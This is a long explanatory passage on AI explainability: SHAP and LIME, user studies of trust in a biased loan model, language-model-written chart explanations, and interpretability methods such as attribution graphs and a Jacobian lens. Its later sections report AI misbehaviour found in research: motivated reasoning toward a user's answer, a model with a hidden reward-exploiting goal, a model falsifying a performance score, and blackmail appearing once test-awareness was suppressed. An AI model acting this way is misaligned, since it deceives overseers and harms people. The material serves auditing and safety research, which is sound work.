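| Sex first | 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Degree first | 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25 | 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20 |
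| Average | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Adding the two averages to the base value gives the model's prediction, 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.80. For a woman with a degree, the same calculation gives −0.20 for sex and +0.15 for the degree, so the model's prediction is 0.35 − 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.30. Someone who saw the two charts side by side would notice that her sex lowers the prediction and that the same degree raises it by less than in the first case.

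The contributions always add up to the prediction in this way, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. LIME does not guarantee it. Its linear model estimated 0.7 for the "not bad" review, where the classifier gave 0.8. If a deleted word is treated as unknown, SHAP would give "not" +0.25 and "bad" −0.05, so "bad" would count against the prediction. LIME gave them +0.4 and +0.1, so "bad" counted in favor of it.

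Lundberg and Lee argue for SHAP's answer with a theorem. Once the researcher has defined what it means for a feature to be missing, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: local accuracy, no contribution from missing features, and consistency. Consistency means that a feature's contribution must not shrink if the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much in every combination. Lundberg and Lee also show that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values if particular weights replace its distance-based ones.

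An exact calculation needs f(S) for every set of features. There are 32 sets for five features and more than a million for twenty, so programs estimate the values. A common shortcut assumes that the features are unrelated. As a result, SHAP, like LIME, can base an explanation on applicants who could not exist.

To show that SHAP values match human intuition, Lundberg and Lee gave 30 people a rule for a sickness score. A patient with only a fever or only a cough scored 5, a patient with both scored 2, and a patient with neither scored 0. For a patient with both, SHAP gives each symptom the average of 5 − 0 and 2 − 5, which is 1 point. When the participants divided the credit themselves, their answers agreed with SHAP much more than with the other methods. But they already knew the rule, so the study didn't test whether someone who doesn't know how a model works could learn it from a SHAP chart.

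### Other charts of the same decision

A SHAP waterfall plot starts at the base value and adds an arrow for each feature, pointing right if the feature raised the prediction and left if it lowered it. A force plot lays the same contributions end to end in a single bar. Three other tools present a decision differently:

- ELI5 lists the features in a table with green rows for those that raised the score and red rows for those that lowered it.
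- Anchors gives an if-then rule that is enough to fix the decision almost regardless of the other features.
- Ceteris-paribus charts show, feature by feature, how the prediction would change if only that feature changed.

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) developed rules to explain predictions because users of LIME could not tell which other cases an explanation applied to. One rule, for a model of loans on the Lending Club website, was that a credit score of 649 or below means "bad loan". The rule clearly applies to everyone with such a score, and they required the model's prediction to match it at least 95% of the time. For applicants with somewhat higher scores, the rule also had to include the size of the loan.

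Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed judging people's understanding of a model strictly, by whether they can correctly predict what it will do in new cases. Someone who feels sure of their predictions but is often wrong does not understand the model, however clear the explanation seemed.

### Comparing six displays of a biased model

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested how the design of such charts affects non-experts. They point out that European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They first collected 26 visualizations from 20 publicly available tools and sorted them by 27 yes-or-no design properties, such as whether colour shows the direction of a feature's effect, whether the chart prints the size of the effect as a number, and whether it includes other possible applicants. They then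 chose six displays that covered most of these properties: the two SHAP plots, LIME's bar chart, ELI5, Anchors and ceteris-paribus charts.

The experiments consisted of eleven online surveys with about 75 people each. After the researchers removed careless responses, 818 participants remained, with 438 in the comparison of the six displays and 380 in follow-up experiments. About three quarters knew nothing about machine learning or were beginners.

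Participants saw seven cases in which a model recommended granting or refusing a loan. Three cases described a man, three described a woman, and the seventh compared a man and a woman whose data differed only in sex but who received different recommendations. The researchers had trained the model on census data to predict income from age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. On test data, the model approved loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

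The researchers measured three things:

- Comprehension was the number of correct answers to factual questions, such as whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most, and which features pushed towards "yes" or "no".
- Perceived bias came from yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model was fair and whether it included potentially discriminating factors.
- Trust came from ratings of, among other things, the model's accuracy and how far participants would trust it to decide on a loan for themselves or for other people.

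Every display that showed contribution values used the same values in the same order, so the scores for "LIME" apply to the design of its chart, not its algorithm.

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus charts | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
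| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People understood the model much better when the display stated the size and direction of each feature's effect than when they had to infer them. The questions somewhat favoured such displays, because ceteris-paribus charts are not meant to rank features by importance, as Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge, and an Anchors rule gives conditions sufficient for a decision without ranking them.

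The two displays that people understood least also produced the most trust. Across all participants, comprehension and trust had a correlation of −0.28. This relationship is modest, accounting for about 8% of the variation in trust, but it runs opposite to the common assumption that trust rises with comprehension.

Kaufman and colleagues traced the link between comprehension and lower trust to perceived bias. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. The product is a loss of about 0.63 points of trust for each point of comprehension. Apart from this indirect link, comprehension had almost no relationship with trust (0.05 points, which could easily be chance). People who understood the model better trusted it less because they recognized that it treated women worse.

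Jabbour's clinicians, by contrast, kept following biased models even when heat maps should have exposed the bias. This may be because participants in the loan study only had to notice a feature labelled "sex" and object to it, whereas the clinicians had to work out from a highlighted bone that a model was relying on age. Kaufman and colleagues suspect that seeing sex among the features prepared some people to find bias, so the label may have made the task too easy. Many real cases are harder because a model that never receives an applicant's sex can still disadvantage women through features such as occupation or working hours, and a chart would show only the contributions of those features.

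Participants' beliefs about how the model would treat them affected their trust more than any difference between displays did. They trusted the model more when they thought it would give them a loan and, to a lesser extent, when they thought it would refuse them and be right to do so. Kaufman and colleagues compared people who held either belief with the rest, using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For trust, d was 1.26. For perceived bias, it was −0.98, meaning that people who held either belief saw less bias in the model.

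Participants also named colour most often as a helpful part of the displays for understanding the model, with 186 people listing it among the most helpful elements and 31 among the least. Only 16 people listed the base value, which SHAP's sums depend on, among the most helpful, while 52 listed it among the least. Some people found SHAP's colours confusing because red stands for a positive contribution.

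### Changing the model and changing the display

Because the six displays differ in many ways at once, comparing them cannot prove cause and effect. Kaufman and colleagues therefore ran three experiments, each with two groups who saw the same seven cases. The table gives the effect sizes as Cohen's d.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the effects of features explicitly | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
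| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Replacing a simple display of the biased model with a busier one | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the experiment on explicitness, both groups saw ceteris-paribus charts of the biased model. One group could also hover over the charts to see the size and direction of each feature's effect. This group understood the model better, saw more bias in it and trusted it less, which confirms that the design of a display can cause all three changes. The experiment doesn't prove that trust fell because people saw the bias, since all three measures changed together.

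To test the effect of fairness, the researchers combined the most helpful elements of several tools into one display. One group used it to examine the biased model, while the other used it to examine a model trained to approve similar shares of men and women, and of older and younger people. The fairer model was slightly less accurate (79.0% versus 81.4%), but people trusted it more.

This comes close to the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed for warranted trust, because trust followed the model's quality, at least with a display that people understood well. But some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because it used sex and age at all. All 19 non-binary participants across the surveys considered the models they saw discriminatory. Expecting a loan for themselves also strongly affected participants' trust, and the two models may have differed in how many participants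 expected one.

The last experiment raises the most doubt about using trust as a measure of success. Two groups saw the same biased model through different displays. One display was simplified and had no axes. The other was busier and showed ceteris-paribus charts when a participant hovered over a feature. Comprehension was almost identical in the two groups, but people who used the busier display saw less bias in the model and trusted it more.

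The busier display reduced perceived bias by 0.27, almost as much as the fairer model's 0.33, and raised trust by nearly half as much as the fairer model did. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different starting points. But a lender that wanted customers to trust a biased model could apparently achieve this more cheaply by changing the display than by repairing the model. The lender would not have to hide anything, because the busier display contained more information than the simple one.

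The reason trust rose is less certain. People may have overlooked the bias among so many charts, as Kaufman and colleagues believe. People may also have taken a richer display as a sign of careful work and so judged the model more favourably on every question. Either way, the extra trust had nothing to do with the model's quality, so it was unwarranted as Jacovi and colleagues use the word.

All these results concern stated trust, since participants never had to accept a loan decision from the model or risk anything on it. Kaufman and colleagues say that decisions or games with something at stake might measure trust more accurately. They also tested only one strongly biased model with few features. A real lender's model may use many more features, and its faults may be less familiar than discrimination against women.

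### Adding text written by a language model

A language model could explain charts in words to people who find them hard to read. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested this in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* with 128 online participants and seven scenarios. In the credit scenario, a bar chart ranked features by how much they contributed to a model's predictions of default. Other scenarios included a LIME chart of heart attack risk, a SHAP chart of one patient's risk of death, and a heat map of a circuit board from Senoner's factory experiment.

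The researchers gave each chart to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a description of the model behind it. They asked for a text in six parts: what the model does, what type of chart this is, how to read it, what it shows in this case, an example or analogy, and the practical implication. Each participant rated all seven scenarios twice, once with the chart alone and once with the chart and the text. Half of them began with the text and half without it.

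After each scenario, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model works and one about trusting its prediction. With the text, average perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points from 3.61, and average perceived trust rose by 0.26 points from 3.76. Both averages rose in all seven scenarios, though the gain in trust was not statistically significant in one. An earlier study with 63 people and texts written by GPT-4o found slightly larger gains.

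Results varied a good deal around the averages. About a quarter of participants rated their understanding lower with the text than without it, and a fifth rated their trust lower. People who rarely used explanation tools gained more than those who used them often. Gains were largest for the two charts rated lowest for understanding without the text, the heat map and a crowded SHAP chart of manufacturing quality. This would be expected if the text helped people with charts they could not read.

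The evidence for trust is weaker than the evidence for perceived understanding. People who see a chart both with and without text may guess that the text is supposed to help, and rate it accordingly. Truss and colleagues therefore also compared only the first half of each session, when one group had seen only charts with text and the other only charts without it. Perceived understanding was again 0.35 points higher with text, but trust was only 0.10 points higher, which could easily be chance. They attribute this to the smaller amount of data. But the estimate was also less than half as large, and a gain of 0.26 would have been statistically significant even with this much data.

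### Whether the text was right and whether people understood it

Truss and colleagues checked the generated texts before using them. They compared the results of three prompts with explanations written by experts. They also tried six language models, had two language models grade the results against expert answers, and chose the model with the fewest errors. They do not report how many errors remained, and they showed the texts to participants unedited. SHAP or LIME may misdescribe the model, and the generated text may then also misdescribe the chart. A participant who needs the text to read the chart would struggle to notice that second error.

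The study measured whether participants felt they understood the models but didn't test whether they did. In surveys by Kaufman and colleagues, people's ratings of their own understanding had a correlation of only 0.33 with their scores on factual questions. To show understanding by the standard in *Anchors*, Truss's participants would have had to predict what the models would do in new cases.

Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit two possibilities. The text may have given people a better understanding, or a logical-sounding explanation may have created an "illusion" of one. For important decisions, they recommend testing people's comprehension, their ability to find errors, and how much they rely on the model.

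The time participants spent gives some reason to suspect an illusion. The text about the circuit board had nearly 200 words, which would take most people most of a minute to read. Half of the participants spent less than 15 seconds on that page, including the time to enter their ratings, so many must have skimmed the text or read only part of it. Yet this scenario had the largest gain in perceived understanding, at 0.53 points. In the earlier study with GPT-4o, people spent about twice as long on a page when it had a text, and the gains were similar, so the amount of reading does not seem to have mattered much.

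Some of the texts also promoted what they were explaining. The instructions required the language model to end with how the display helps real users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text about the circuit board cited the gain in inspectors' accuracy from Senoner's experiment. The figures were correct, but they describe the benefits of heat maps in general and do not show whether this prediction is correct. Without the two scenarios with such favourable figures, the gains were somewhat smaller, at 0.31 points for understanding and 0.21 for trust, so the figures cannot explain the whole effect. The other texts still followed the same instructions, however.

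### Why trust fell in one study and rose in the other

Kaufman and colleagues found that people who understood a model better trusted it less, while Truss and colleagues found that people who felt they understood it better trusted it more. Both results can be true, partly because the studies measured different things. Kaufman's participants had to name the feature that decided a loan, and a person can feel well informed by a fluent text without being able to do that.

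The models also differed in what people could discover about them. Kaufman's charts described a model with an obvious fault, so people who understood it had a reason to trust it less. Truss and colleagues did not plant a fault in any of their models or vary the models' quality, so their participants had less reason for distrust. Kaufman's own experiments support this explanation, since people who used a clear display trusted the fairer model more than the biased one. Understanding a model seems to raise or lower trust depending on what people find out.

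The studies also measured different kinds of trust. Truss and colleagues asked about confidence in a particular prediction, while several of Kaufman's questions were about letting the model decide on loans for oneself and for others. An applicant may believe that a model predicted her income correctly and still object to a bank using it.

Trust alone is a poor basis for choosing how to explain loan decisions. In Kaufman's results, ceteris-paribus charts had the highest trust score of the six displays. They also had nearly the lowest score for comprehension and the lowest for perceived bias, even though the model they described approved loans for men about seventeen times as often as for women. A lender that tested a generated text as Truss and colleagues did would see trust rise, but could not tell whether customers had understood a sound model or overlooked the faults of a bad one.

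To tell these apart, an experimenter has to check whether trust rises for a good model and falls for a bad one. Neither study did this with generated text. People should trust the biased model less if a text beside Kaufman's charts points out that an applicant's sex lowered her score, but they might trust it more if the text dwells on how the chart supports human judgement.

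## Attribution graphs: tracing how a language model reaches an answer

Truss and colleagues asked a language model to explain charts of other models. Language models explain their own answers just as fluently, but these explanations may not reflect what the model computed. Lipton had warned of this problem in models trained to sound like human explainers. Anyone who wants to know what a model computed has to look inside it. In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two papers on the attribution graph, a display made for this purpose. It is meant for researchers checking a model's internal steps, not for customers who need reassurance.

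### Anthropic's reasons

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. In the second paper, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues write that the mechanisms behind language models' abilities are mostly unknown, and that this becomes less acceptable as the models grow more capable and people use them for more things. They want to understand models well enough to "assess their fitness for purpose". In discussing medical advice, they say that seeing a model's reasoning could increase trust in its answers or, if appropriate, decrease it.

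Lindsey and colleagues compare themselves to biologists because the mechanisms inside a language model arose through training rather than design. Researchers may not know what to look for, so the team wanted a tool for generating hypotheses that experiments can then test. They also hoped to audit models for reasoning that does not appear in the models' answers.

### From neurons to features

A language model reads text as tokens and repeatedly predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) between them are groups of neurons that process the information at each token.

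A graph of these neurons would be hard to read because many respond to several unrelated things, like the unit in an image classifier that responded to cats, foxes and cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One likely reason is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. Its units are called features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

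Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖w‖ · a)

The first sum runs over the layers and measures how far the imitation ŷ is from the MLP's real output y. The second runs over the features, where a is a feature's activation, ‖w‖ is the size of its contributions to the outputs per unit of activation, and c is a constant. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off near 1, so this penalty depends largely on how many features are active. With a larger λ, fewer features are active at once, but the imitation is less exact. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token. Many of the features respond to something a person can recognize, such as the state of Texas.

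Replacing the MLPs with the features gives a "replacement model". For a small research model with 18 layers, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly demanding, since the researchers used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

### Tracing influence on one prompt

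To draw the graph for a single prompt, a program takes these steps:

1. Run the prompt through the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. Keep these patterns fixed from here on.
2. Work out which features are active. Wherever they fail to reproduce an MLP's output, add an "error node" that makes up the difference. On this prompt, the corrected replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original.
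3. Compute how strongly each feature, token and error node influences each later feature and the output. These influences are the edges of the graph.
4. Prune the graph by removing the nodes and edges that matter least to the output.

The influence of a source s on a target t is:

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source, and w(s → t) is the rate at which the target's input rises with it. Because the program holds the attention patterns and a few other quantities fixed, the influences on a feature add up to its total input. In an invented example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives input from a "Texas" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5, a "capital" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.2, and an error node that contributes −0.1. The total is 2.0 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 2.5, most of it from "Texas". The "Austin" feature becomes active if this total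 exceeds its threshold.

A feature can also affect the answer through other features. To measure this, the program ignores the signs of the edges and converts their weights into shares of each node's input. It then multiplies the shares along each path to the output and adds the results. If "Texas" supplies 60% of the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" supplies 50% of the input to the output, that path has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A direct edge worth 0.1 would bring the total influence of "Texas" to 0.4.

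Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph must be pruned before anyone can read it. Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of pruning for a prompt that the model completes with an acronym. Their completeness score estimates how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or pruned nodes.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
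|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Unlike *Summit*'s graph of a whole class of images, each of these graphs is a local explanation of one prompt.

### Labelling the nodes by hand

The pruned graph opens in a web browser, where a researcher can follow paths from node to node. Clicking a node shows passages of text that activate its feature, with highlights on the tokens where the feature is most active, and a list of the words it promotes or suppresses. The researcher uses these to label the feature. Features near the input or output are easiest to label because they usually respond to, or promote, particular words, while those in the middle layers are more abstract.

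The researcher then combines nodes with similar roles into "supernodes". In one example, the model correctly supplied the last three letters of NDAG, the acronym for a fictional National Digital Analytics Group. Three of the active features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered here, so Ameisen and colleagues grouped the three into one supernode. The published diagrams mostly show a few supernodes joined by arrows.

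Much therefore depends on the researcher's judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. They generally found labels written by people more reliable than automatic ones. They did not measure how coherent their groups were, leaving readers to judge.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

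In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both lead to features that promote "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the model seems to have used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting their activations to a negative multiple of the usual values. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features became less active, the features that promote naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named another state's capital. Suppressing "capital" had little effect on "Texas" but weakened the features that promote naming a capital. When they suppressed those features directly, the model completed the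 sentence with something other than a capital.

In a further test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the intermediate step. They drew a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found features for California. They then returned to the original sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento", California's capital. If the model had relied only on a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should not have had this effect. Replacing Texas with places that are not US states also changed the answer, but sometimes the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly.

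Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that, because of how they intervene, some effects on other features are bound to agree with the graph. They consider changes in the model's answer the most important evidence because the method does not guarantee them. They also chose their labels and groups before running the tests, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

### Two accounts of 36 + 59

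The second example compares the graph with the model's own explanation. Haiku was asked for 36 + 59 and answered 95. When asked how it got that, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

The graph showed no sign of carrying. One group of features used approximate values of the two numbers to estimate the sum as "near 92". Another group dealt only with the last digits. One of its features was active when the first number ended in 6 and the second in 9, and promoted sums ending in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" gave 95. Lindsey and colleagues found the same features in a graph of the exact conversation in which the model gave its explanation.

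"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. If so, the model's explanation describes how people add and is not evidence of how the model adds.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths separately. Suppressing the features for the last digit disrupted the path that computed the final 5 but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 in 59 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

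Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for 6 and 9 active outside arithmetic problems, just before the year 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This supports the label better than more addition problems would have, because the citation contains no reference to addition.

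### Looking for hidden reasons

A model's explanation can also hide something a developer would want to know, such as that the model worked backwards from the user's answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to work out five times the cosine of 23,423 and told it that the user had calculated the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had computed it, but the graph showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's figure, the model's working changed to fit it. When the problem instead involved the square root of 64, which the model could calculate, it got the root right whatever answer the user suggested.

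Lindsey and colleagues also examined a language model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. Developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers during training. This language model had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and not to disclose this. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature connected with these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same texts when they removed the conversational format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

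These results are encouraging for auditing, but in both cases the researchers knew roughly what they were looking for. An auditor who did not know that the second model had a hidden goal would have had to notice the feature among millions and guess what it meant.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these explain only a small part of what the model does.

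Some of the loss comes from the transcoder, whose error in reconstructing Haiku's MLP outputs was 21.7% on a normalized scale. In a graph, this error appears as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no causes or labels of their own. In one example, a user disguised a request for malicious software with irregular spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder is probably worse at imitating the model on unusual inputs like this one, which auditors are likely to care about.

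The graphs also don't explain how attention patterns form, because the method holds those patterns fixed. When Haiku chose "1945" from a list of possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it answered "B" because of a feature active on option B. The graph did not show how the model identified B as correct, since that depended on which tokens the attention layers attended to. The graphs omit inactive features too, although a model may answer a question because something has switched off a feature for "can't answer".

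Even where the transcoder reproduces an output, it may compute it differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by disturbing features and comparing the effects with the graphs' predictions. The predicted influence of one feature on another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect. One layer after a disturbance, the replacement model and the original had changed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the differences grew over later layers. In the case studies, the researchers typically tried several layers for each intervention and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes the tests more favourable to the graphs.

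Reading the graphs also takes a lot of skilled work. A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and Lindsey and colleagues admit that people need time to become proficient with the interface. The labels researchers give to features can also be wrong. For addition, the researchers could check a feature against a grid of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had written from text passages alone. For example, they had thought one feature simply represented sums ending in 5, when it represented adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. They expected labelling to be harder still for subjects such as refusals, which have no such grid.

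A simple label can also hide differences between features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during". They found no feature that was active in all of them, so what they would have labelled "say 'during'" was a collection of narrower features.

### Critics and replies

If the transcoder introduces errors, researchers might do better to build the graph from the neurons themselves. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons underrated neurons by measuring the combined output of each MLP instead of the activations of its neurons. They looked for the smallest set of units that could account for how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, chooses between singular and plural verbs.

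Arora and colleagues tested the chosen units in two ways. First, they kept those units and set all the others to their average activations. If the chosen units are sufficient, the model should still prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". Then they set only the chosen units to their averages, which should make the preference disappear. About 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests. Using the neurons' activations instead of the MLP outputs had made the sets about 100 times smaller, and a better method of computing influence closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders, another way of extracting features. They also repeated the Dallas task and found small sets of neurons that represented steps such as getting from a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer.

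This seriously challenges the idea that researchers need a second network, which takes a lot of computation to train and never quite matches the first. Ameisen and colleagues had already said that neurons could work in their graphs, but in their tests transcoder features did substantially better than neurons on accuracy, sparsity and how well language models could interpret them. Arora and colleagues measured something different. They showed that few neurons are needed to control a grammatical choice, and they compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, not cross-layer transcoders. Researchers still have to label a set of 200 neurons, which is harder if each neuron also responds to unrelated things.

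Some of the method's own developers, including Lindsey and Ameisen, also criticized it in an August 2025 post written with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. They point out that other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry. Anthropic's graphs did not reveal this and instead showed separate features for particular combinations of digits, perhaps because the transcoder breaks a continuous shape into pieces. The graph for 36 + 59 may therefore correctly show which information the model used but misrepresent how that information is organized.

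The post also notes that a graph records only one calculation. To learn a model's general method for adding two numbers, researchers would have to compare many graphs. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a similar problem with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which had to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. The features Goodfire found helped explain the prediction but suggested a somewhat different mechanism from the one earlier researchers had described.

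Cross-layer features can also make a graph look simpler than the model. For a question about the capitals of Croatia and Denmark, a transcoder with separate features for each layer produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues consider the simplification a benefit for the reader but acknowledge that it would hide a real process if "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features in the original model reinforce each other from layer to layer.

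### Open tools and Neuronpedia

The original graphs described models that outsiders could not examine. In May 2025, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme worked with Decode Research to release software that draws attribution graphs for openly available models (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the inner workings of language models, hosts the interactive display, so people can make a graph without installing anything.

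Users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by August, according to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues. Lin (2025) reported in *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* that the site also began that month to let users change features from the graph and see the effect on the output. This is valuable because a reader can test a feature's label instead of taking it on trust.

The Dallas result has been reproduced outside Anthropic. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model, the graph again went from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and it also contained shortcuts. Developers have also worked on the missing attention patterns. Neuronpedia (2026) lists a tool from the research group OpenMOSS that includes attention in its graphs.

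### Reading words the model has not written

An auditor with thousands of transcripts can't spend hours labelling a graph for each. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a display that needs far less interpretation because it consists of words from the model's vocabulary.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would change the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. A program averages these rates of change over 1,000 prompts to get one table of numbers, J, for each layer. It then applies this formula to the residual stream h:

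lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the table the model uses to turn its final layer into a score for every token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging over many prompts shows what the activation generally leads the model to say, rather than its effect in one text.

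The display shows the top word at every token and layer. A user can pin a word and see a heat map of its rank throughout the prompt. For the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. This resembles the swap of Texas for California, but nobody had to label any features first.

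The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It also lists words without showing how one leads to another, whereas an attribution graph shows these links with arrows. Gurnee and colleagues compare the patterns the lens finds to the "global workspace", a theory of how information in the brain becomes available for conscious thought and speech, but they take no position on whether models have experiences.

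### Internal evidence in safety assessments

Developers can use such displays to check a model before release. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a case from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was supposed to improve a system's performance score, but instead edited the file that contained it. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" as it typed the false figures. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the figures look plausible.

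The edit was visible in the model's actions, so a person reading the transcript, or a tool like Docent, could have found it. The lens added evidence that the edit was not an innocent mistake, which could matter to a developer deciding how to respond. However, a word such as "realistic" can be interpreted in other ways.

Internal evidence is more useful when a model's behaviour looks good. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. Unlike some earlier Claude models, it never blackmailed him. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, which suggests that it had recognized the scenario as staged. When the researchers removed the internal patterns for these words and related ones, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. Its good behaviour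 may therefore have depended partly on recognizing the test, which the original answers alone could not reveal. Removing the patterns may also have disturbed the model in other ways, so the result does not show how often it would blackmail someone in real use.

Anthropic invited outside researchers to assess the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports that he replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He would like to use the lens to audit Google's Gemini models, and notes that ten short prompts seem to be enough to build it.

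Nanda expects the lens to be moderately useful, mainly for suggesting explanations an auditor had not considered. He also expects many false positives, from errors in the method or from people misreading the words, and doubts the lens will catch everything important. An auditor who sees "fraud" in the display would still have to change the pattern and check whether the model's behaviour also changes.
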